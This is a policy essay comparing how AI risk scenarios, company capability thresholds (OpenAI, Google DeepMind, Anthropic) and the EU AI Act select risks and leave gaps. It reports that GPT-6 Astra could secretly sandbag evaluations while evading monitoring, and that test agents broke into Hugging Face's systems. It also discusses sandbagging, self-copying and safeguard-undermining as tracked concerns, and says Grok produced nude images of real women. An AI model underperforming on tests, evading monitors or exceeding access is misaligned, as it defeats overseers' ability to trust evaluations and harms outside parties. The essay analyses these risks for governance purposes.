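The published chart shows only two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. Özcan and colleagues say that they have not defined these axes precisely and that the scenarios' positions are approximate. The team had built the scenarios with nine factors, which the two axes summarise, but a reader who sees only the chart could mistake it for an ordinary scenario matrix.

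### How job losses got an axis of their own

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science treats the same uncertainty very differently. The original 2023 version had five main uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The Office eliminated those it judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

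In the original version, job losses were a sub-question under adoption. Peer reviewers objected, and the 2026 version gives job losses a separate axis to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. In two of the new scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI reaches a similar level of ability, but in one people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the other AI displaces a large share of office workers. The Centre for Future Generations had treated job losses as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, and planners who assume this have little reason to write such a pair.

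Public trust may now be given too little weight, as job losses were in 2023. The Office lists trust as one of several questions under adoption, although it says trust could be among the most important influences on whether people use AI. The Office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, while admitting that it might not be. A world with very capable AI that most people refuse to use therefore gets little attention.

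The Office sensibly leaves new UK government action out of its scenarios, because officials need to test possible actions against them. It also acknowledges that the axes don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, job quality and inequality, and suggests that policymakers develop these parts of the scenarios themselves.

Emotional dependence on chatbots appears as a story detail in "Slow Burn", where many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. This scenario has the lowest score for adoption, so an official looking only at the axes would hardly expect the problem there. The Office warns that points raised in one scenario may apply to all of them, but an official who assigned each problem to a single scenario would miss this.

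Neither the Office nor the Centre gives likelihoods for its scenarios, so readers can't work out how much probability lies outside them.

### Running the cases before choosing the factors

Scenario discovery reverses the usual order by testing a policy before defining the scenarios. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert of RAND, an American research organisation, set out the method in their 2010 paper *Thinking inside the box*. Analysts simulate a chosen policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of conditions and mark the cases in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of those cases, such as "demand is high and rainfall is low". Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes the purpose as finding the conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

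Each description defines a "box", a range of values for some of the factors. Analysts judge a box partly by two measures:

- Coverage is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of failures in all the cases.
- Density is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of cases inside it.

Coverage here therefore refers to simulated failures, rather than to risks as in a taxonomy. In the earlier example with ten uncertainties, each cell of the matrix built on A and B has 25% coverage and 25% density. The box "C and D are both yes" has 100% coverage and 100% density, and an algorithm could find it even if the planners had ranked C and D last.

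Real results are less tidy. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* imitates Bryant and Lempert's analysis with 882 cases, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100% but its coverage is only 51%. Analysts can widen a box to catch more of the failures, but this usually takes in more successes too. The first box also restricts six factors, which is a lot for a decision-maker to keep in mind. Analysts try to keep that number small so that the box is easier to interpret.

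Planners have used the method for practical decisions. The website Uncertain Futures describes how analysts used a scenario in California's 2013 water plan to compare other strategies for supplying cities, farms and rivers in the Central Valley.

Scenario discovery would be harder to apply to AI. Analysts can model rainfall and water demand reasonably well, but a model of how AI affects friendship or political trust would rest largely on guesses. The method is a good way to choose axes from a list of factors, but the algorithm searches only among the factors that someone put into the model. If nobody included emotional dependence, no number of simulations would find it. Coverage of 51% also does not mean that the box accounts for half the danger, unless analysts sampled the cases according to their likelihood.

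### Describing catastrophic risks by dimensions

Some researchers use axes to describe risks instead of futures. In Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, there are six risks and seven dimensions. The dimensions are:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful
- whether humans, AI systems or both are the source
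- whether one AI agent is involved or several
- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a direct or a secondary effect

This design can describe a risk that falls between a taxonomy's categories. In the earlier example of many banks sharing one lending model, an assessor could use Chin's dimensions to record that the causes interact, which a heading such as "reliability" does not show.

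The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations. The six risks in Chin's summary table cover only 31 of them, even if entries marked "variable" count as every possible value. (The number is 40 under the looser description of gradual loss of control elsewhere in the paper.) Some of the empty combinations suggest risks to investigate, though many may be meaningless. The two risks that Chin classes as clearly intentional, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, both involve a single AI agent and a simple chain of causes. None of the six is an intentional harm that works through many interacting agents, such as a trader deliberately provoking other firms' trading systems into a crash. Chin discusses the 2010 Flash Crash, in which interacting algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value in under half an hour, but only as an example of unintended harm.

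None of the seven dimensions covers speed, even though two of the six risks are "sudden" and "gradual" loss of control. Chin acknowledges that other useful dimensions may be missing and that the list of risks is incomplete. Three of the risks were included because AI companies typically test for the relevant capabilities, so the selection partly reflects what those companies chose to test.

### Stretching people's thinking instead of covering the future

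Many scenario planners would reply that people who count missing combinations misunderstand what a matrix is for. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that planners interpret the method in significantly different ways, even within one school. The question in their subtitle is whether the matrix is a "grid" or a set of "frames". The cells of a grid should divide up the possible futures, so a missing future is a defect. But if the matrix provides frames, four good stories may be plenty, because each is a way for people to look at their own situation afresh.

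Ramirez also works on the Oxford Scenario Planning Approach, which takes the second view. The OECD's *The Oxford Scenario Planning Approach for Public Policy* (2024) describes its purpose as "strategic reframing", which means immersing people in future worlds that challenge their deepest assumptions. A matrix may also help people who disagree to work together. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt's study of how professional futurists work, says the technique aims to align differing perspectives on the future.

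This is a good defence of using a matrix in a workshop. A ministry that had never considered mass unemployment could learn a lot from "The Age of Displacement", even if the World Economic Forum had left out many other futures. Those omissions would matter little, because nobody would be relying on the four scenarios to show that a plan was safe.

The defence is much weaker once people use the stories to test plans. Futuribles recommends testing policies with the matrix to ensure they are robust "within a range of environments", and the Government Office for Science wants departments to stress-test their plans against its scenarios. The World Economic Forum goes further and derives nine "no-regret" strategies from its matrix to help businesses "prepare today for any scenario". The matrix can show at most that these strategies make sense in its four stories. One of them is to invest in teams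 of people and AI agents, which a business might well regret if a regulator later banned such agents from its industry.

Planners who want to use a matrix as a test can look for such cases with fairly little effort by taking each story, reversing one assumption that is not on an axis, and asking whether the plan still works. If there are ten yes-or-no uncertainties and two of them are the axes, the other eight can each be reversed in all four stories, for a total of 32 checks. In the World Economic Forum's case, one check would be to rewrite "Supercharged Progress" with regulators who keep up.

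## Capability threshold lists and their entry criteria

Unlike a scenario matrix, a list of capability thresholds obliges a company to act. If a model reaches a threshold, a company that follows its own list will hold the model back until it has added the matching safeguards. Each entry can therefore be expensive, so companies keep their lists short by setting conditions that a risk must meet before it is added. If a risk doesn't meet them, no test result will trigger the list's safeguards for it.

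### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any category needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. A model would reach the High threshold for self-improvement, for instance, if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would.

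OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible account of how the capability would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
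- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent them.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so the list can be hard to get onto even if each criterion looks lenient. If every serious risk independently had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, only about a third would make the list (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real share left out is probably smaller, because a risk that people can describe precisely is usually easier to measure too. But a very dangerous risk can still fail the measurability criterion because nobody has invented a good test for it.

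The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. It also recommends changes to the framework. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate", but the framework has no procedure for outsiders to propose a new category or appeal against an exclusion.

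### The second tier

OpenAI also has five Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm:

- acting for long periods without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding an ability
- surviving and copying itself without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping someone create nuclear or radiological weapons

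For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and publish summaries where feasible, but it does not set High or Critical thresholds.

OpenAI had nuclear and radiological weapons in a Tracked Category in 2023 but later moved them to the Research Categories, although the possible harm had not become smaller. It did so partly because of physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The blogger thezvi accepts this change as reasonable prioritisation but objects to the similar treatment of self-copying AI, arguing that a need for more research doesn't make a risk go away. He wants OpenAI to define thresholds for all the Research Categories anyway and rely on qualitative judgement until it has better tests.

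Sandbagging fits awkwardly in the second tier because it can affect the results for every Tracked Category. A model that deliberately underperformed on biology tests could appear to be safely below the threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, and it clearly didn't hide its hacking ability, since OpenAI placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the finding makes a low score in any other category harder to trust.

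### Gradual disempowerment and the five criteria

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over social functions. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would no longer depend on its citizens' work, so it might have less reason to listen to them. This could happen without any attack, and each step could look like an improvement at the time.

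This risk probably meets two of the criteria. The pathway is plausible enough to investigate, and the outcome is net new, because no government in 2021 could have run a country without people doing most of the work.

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as severe is less clear. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and gradual disempowerment might involve none of these for years. The economy could even grow faster. Enormous harm might follow eventually, because people who had lost all influence would be unable to protect themselves. But this argument depends on a further uncertain step.

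The process is slow by definition, so its harms are not instantaneous. They could be irremediable, depending on when they are assessed. Early on, voters could still reverse the trend, perhaps by requiring human officials to make certain decisions, but later they might no longer have the power to do so. OpenAI's wording refers to the outcome "once realized", so the risk would probably qualify under a literal reading. But a company that waited for proof that the loss was permanent would act too late.

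The clearest failure is on measurability. Suppose one country uses a model to draft letters for officials, while another uses the same model to decide benefit claims, court cases and the national budget. The model would get the same score on any capability test, although people in the second country have given up far more influence. Researchers could try to measure the share of public decisions that people still make, but that share depends on the society, so OpenAI couldn't find it by testing a model before release.

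Gradual disempowerment therefore can't become a Tracked Category under the current criteria. It could perhaps become a Research Category, but none of the existing five covers it. The Research Categories are also a list of capabilities, whereas this risk would come from people using AI on a very large scale for many ordinary tasks, such as writing reports and handling claims.

OpenAI can reasonably leave gradual disempowerment out of a list of company safeguards, because it is hard to say what safeguard a threshold for it should trigger. If one company withheld its model, governments and employers would probably buy a competitor's. But the omission does not show that the risk is small, because the criterion the risk most clearly fails has nothing to do with its size.

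### How persuasion left the list and came back

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the first version of its framework, in December 2023. It defined each level by comparing a model with human persuaders, reasoning that a model could produce any content up to its level at almost no cost.

| Level | Persuasive effect comparable to |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
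| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI said that a model at the Critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it was at Medium or below with safeguards in place.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the persuasion category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. *OpenAI updated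 its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the change meant OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them.

In 2023 the old category included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. Deception is now under the Research Category for undermining safeguards, and social engineering is under the one for long-range autonomy. Neither tier covers mass persuasion of the public.

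OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed. The only explanation thezvi could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. However, OpenAI's sentence also mentions its definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity may have been the problem. A rigged election, though grave, doesn't in itself kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The problem may also have been measurability, since an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn in defense of the decision said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release.

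The reason OpenAI excluded persuasion matters to anyone who wants it restored as a category. If persuasion was excluded because it is hard to measure, a better test could help, but it would not help if OpenAI considered the harm too small.

Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the change ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of risks just as their systems approached them.

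The anonymous researcher also called persuasion more ambiguous than the other risks on the list, with some justification. Goldman and Kahn mention a study by researchers at Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that scored highly on persuasion could spread a conspiracy theory or talk someone out of one, so OpenAI couldn't judge how dangerous the model was from the score alone.

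OpenAI's approach seems adequate for ordinary propaganda. A campaign run through ChatGPT leaves accounts and messages behind, so investigators can find it and shut it down. But monitoring would be a poor defence against persuasion at the Critical level that OpenAI described in 2023, because the harm could begin as soon as people started talking to the model. thezvi accepts that a company can reasonably exclude harms that society can correct after they start, but he objects that people might not want to correct this one because the model would have persuaded them not to.

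The difficulty of testing persuasion is also a reason to study it further, which is the purpose of a Research Category. OpenAI gave no separate reason for leaving persuasion out of this second tier.

In May 2026, OpenAI again covered persuasion, now called "harmful manipulation", in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties. When it announced that document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company had not changed its own criteria, and the list based on them still omits persuasion.

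OpenAI's exploratory approach to manipulation does not fully explain why the category still has no levels. In the same document, it describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, yet it published three of those with examples. It could have done the same for manipulation, starting from the four levels from 2023. Even rough levels would have given outside researchers something to test models against.

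### What happened to the search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework stated that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to watch for unknown risks and make the case for new categories. The team was to include this work in a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

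The term "unknown unknowns" does not appear in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. It is also missing from the list of changes, though thezvi warns readers not to rely on that list because it is incomplete. OpenAI now promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. The section on responsibilities doesn't specifically assign anyone to look for new kinds of risk.

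According to thezvi, OpenAI used to treat unknown risks as a category of threat but now waits until a risk is known before revising its framework. This account is somewhat generous to the old version, which set no levels for unknown risks and so gave the company no way to hold back a model because of them. The team first had to identify a risk and then argue for a new category. Still, in the 2023 version OpenAI made people responsible for the search, set a schedule and designated someone to receive the results. OpenAI promises none of these in the 2025 version.

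In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. It may well still look for unknown risks, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a public commitment to do so.

Other companies do little better. None of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored got more than 10% for this kind of search. The team counted only published commitments, so a company that deletes a promise can lose credit even if its staff keep doing the work. That seems fair, because outsiders can't rely on work that a company is free to stop without telling anyone.

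### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic list

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the new threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches it if it has powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

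A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new evaluations, involving human participants, to test for manipulation. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too difficult to test before release, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a change of opinion in a study may not predict what happens in an election.

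Google's threshold is also fairly narrow because it applies to misuse, which the framework defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. The threshold would not apply if millions of users came to share a chatbot's political opinions because they talked to it every day, since there would be no threat actor.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The new levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the combined area of AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). There are none for manipulation, though Google says it may add more as its threat models develop. A model could therefore become much more manipulative without reaching the Critical Capability Level, the only threshold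 for that risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement.

Anthropic takes a different approach to defining its thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
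- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automating research in important fields

None of the four is about persuasion or cyberattacks. Anthropic says it doesn't intend the policy to be comprehensive and wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on societal impacts.

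| Concern | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Not among the four |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Removed | Yes, with no lower level | Not among the four |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Not among the four |

Two features of Anthropic's policy would make it easier to include gradual disempowerment. First, the policy describes catastrophic risk in ordinary language, with "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as one example, so a risk doesn't need a death toll or a dollar figure to qualify. Second, the threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a system, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act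 independently and deceptively. The two countries in the earlier example, which used the same model very differently, could therefore fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. As written, though, Anthropic's threshold covers only sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also shows that a risk already on a list can be narrowed to the part that is easier to measure. The threshold covers fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because this is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers. That is a sensible reason to start there, but a model that transformed weapons research first could cross the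 threshold as described without failing any of the current tests.

Under Google's framework, if a model reaches none of the listed capability levels, Google will consider its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. But if the list omits a severe risk, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. Google says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk, using sources such as its internal taxonomies and outside research. A risk missing from those taxonomies could therefore also be missing from the thresholds, and Google could approve a model that poses it.

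### The case for a short list

A short list of well-chosen capabilities might cover dozens of scenarios, because different disasters can depend on the same capability. OpenAI chose its 2023 categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" and expected at least one to matter in any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. For example, an AI system that sabotages a power grid and one that copies itself onto stolen servers would both probably need to hack into computers, so one set of hacking tests could provide warning of both.

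This is a good argument for listing capabilities instead of disasters, but it also shows the drawback of removing a capability from the list. If a model could gain dangerous influence just by talking to people, OpenAI would no longer have a threshold for that ability. Gradual disempowerment might not cross a threshold either, because systems that were merely good at ordinary office work could cause it.

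The best evidence for short lists comes from Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's activity as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

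In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI could respond within a day largely because it had already defined the danger and decided in principle what to do about it. It first wrote down a Critical level for cybersecurity in 2023, long before any of its models came close to it. If it had still been arguing in August 2026 about whether hacking belonged on the list, it would probably have lost valuable time.

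OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring the company added in response increases the computing needed to run the covered models by roughly 20%. The response also stopped many training and testing jobs until engineers could move them to more secure systems. No company could respond this way to all 24 kinds of risk in a broad taxonomy.

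Even so, listing a risk did not prevent all harm from it. Earlier in the summer, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The list included this risk, but at the time OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI has since said it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

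Astra also shows that OpenAI treats uncertainty differently once a risk is on the list. The company tightened its safeguards when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it has treated other models in the same cautious way. But uncertainty can keep an unlisted risk off the list, because a risk that OpenAI can't measure doesn't qualify for tracking. If persuasion were still a Tracked Category, weak evidence that a model was extraordinarily persuasive might be enough to delay its release, whereas under the present criteria such weak evidence helps keep persuasion off the list.

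OpenAI could correct much of this imbalance without making its main list longer. A Research Category commits the company to studying a risk, but it doesn't require a pause in training or constant monitoring. OpenAI could bring persuasion back as a Research Category, use its 2023 definitions as a first draft, and publish what result would make persuasion a Tracked Category again.

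## Legal risk categories and what had to be added later

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its list by publishing a new version. Legislators need months or years to change a list written into law, so an omission there can last much longer. The European Union's AI Act has already needed two major additions. The first draft had no suitable category for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and until 2026 the Act did not ban AI tools that make fake nude images of real people.

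### Sorting AI systems by intended purpose

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, only had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI. Most remaining AI software faced no new duties.

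A system could be high-risk because it was part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intended it for a listed use in one of eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

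This works well for software with one job. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows that the program is high-risk before anyone uses it. But the language model GPT-3 could rank applicants, write poems or summarise a court file, and OpenAI did not sell it specifically for any of these uses. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, compares such models to "digital plasticine". In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) describe the heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of the proposal's shortcomings.

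OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, and advertised it as a general-purpose tool that customers could try on almost any task in English. General-purpose AI was therefore an excluded item rather than an unknown technology, since the Commission could have learned about it by asking.

### Who raised the gap before ChatGPT

At least three groups warned the EU in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, predicted that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3 and asked for an assessment of all their intended uses.

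Six days later, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia urged the Commission not to wait until general-purpose AI was more widespread before deciding how to regulate its high-risk uses. They gave the example of a company that adapts a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The proposal did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements, so each might leave them to the other.

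Clarke and colleagues also noticed that the Commission could add new high-risk uses to the list by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. A digital assistant that gave people important medical or financial advice did not seem to fit any of them. They recommended removing this restriction, which would have meant deleting a single point from one article.

The third warning was a letter that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) sent on 27 October 2021 to Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act. In the letter, reproduced in *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* (2021), ICCL objected that the proposal overlooked AI with indeterminate uses, such as GPT-3. It wanted an outside body to assess all foreseeable uses and misuses of such systems before release, so that providers could not choose the lowest risk category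 by default.

Benifei's side did not act on the letter at first. The draft report he wrote with his colleague Dragoș Tudorache in 2022 contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, Open Future's timeline of the negotiations.

ICCL had also warned that low-risk systems could become high-risk in combination, which few AI risk classifications cover. The final Act partly deals with this by including misuse that results from interaction with "other AI systems" in its definition of foreseeable misuse, close to the wording ICCL had proposed. But the Act lacks the test for combinations of low-risk systems that ICCL had also wanted.

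### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dealt with the gap before Parliament did, at first by exempting general-purpose AI.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate provision |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | No duties unless someone uses it for a regulated purpose |
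| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Several high-risk requirements apply if it may have high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's common position | The Commission decides later how the requirements apply |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Agreement between Council and Parliament | Duties for all general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful |

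The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), written under Slovenia's presidency, stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and that offering one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that used one for a high-risk purpose would become the legal provider and take on all the duties.

This settled who was responsible, but the responsible party often couldn't do what was required. Open Future quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who pointed out that a company adapting someone else's model would almost certainly have no right to see its training data or demand changes. Large suppliers such as Google and Microsoft, which could inspect the data and change the model, would have no liability.

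France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted the Slovenian article and applied several of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and technical documentation, to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use. For these systems, "intended purpose" would now mean possible use. Smaller companies would be exempt, as would providers that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

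The US government objected that suppliers might have little idea how customers would use their systems, so some of the duties would be impossible to meet. That is a fair point, but it is the reverse of Edwards's. The developer knows the model and the customer knows the use, so neither can assess the whole risk alone. The French text addressed this by requiring developers to cooperate with the companies that built on their systems.

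Czechia, which held the presidency next, kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the Commission to decide how the requirements would apply to it, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Ten civil society groups asked for firm duties on developers instead, in a letter of 25 October 2022 quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The Council nevertheless adopted the Czech approach on 6 December (Council of the EU, *General Approach on AI Act*, 2022), six days after ChatGPT was released.

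The Council had already been discussing the gap for a year when ChatGPT made it urgent. Open Future describes the earlier discussion as relatively marginal and says ChatGPT "super-charged" it. Parliament's June 2023 position included separate duties for foundation models, and the final agreement followed in December.

Under the agreement, all developers of general-purpose models have duties such as summarising their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission's AI Office can add other models based on criteria such as how many business users they have. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, nearly three years after the first warnings. The AI Office did not begin enforcing it until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission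 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Four specified risks and a duty to look for others

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not list all of those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the details. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the Act. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as a tool for use while external bodies are still developing technical standards.

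Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Because manipulation is on this list, OpenAI covers it again in the document it wrote for regulators. Signatories must also look for other risks by listing those the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, analysing the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic.

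The combination is good on paper, because signatories cannot skip the four best-known dangers and must also search for others. The search also matters because the fixed list became shorter during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, had six main risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, neither of which has its own heading among the final four.

There is little public evidence that the open part has identified any additional risks. In the framework that serves as its public summary for the Code, OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, then lists the same four that the Code specifies. It doesn't name any other risks it considered or explain why none qualified. OpenAI may have searched carefully and found nothing else, and signatories do give the AI Office more detail than they publish, but the public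 summary doesn't show whether OpenAI looked beyond the four specified risks.

Sexual imagery was a good test of the open-ended part of the Code. It does not seem to have been among the main risks in any draft. The final Code mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but only as examples of risks outside the specified four. These examples prompted signatories to consider such risks, but signatories could still decide that they were not systemic.

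It would have had an argument for doing so, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller image generators can also produce fake nudes. But a large company can build an image generator into a service with hundreds of millions of users, which makes abuse far easier and spreads the results further. A definition based on what only advanced models can do gives too little weight to this.

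xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, signed the Code's safety and security chapter in 2025. Within months, users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often did.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Commission's 2021 list of banned practices did not include sexual imagery, although an app called DeepNude had already made headlines in 2019 by removing women's clothes from photographs. The Act's nearest provision covered such images only by requiring people to label deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. A label helps when the danger is deception, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her. The main harm is humiliation, which she suffers even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

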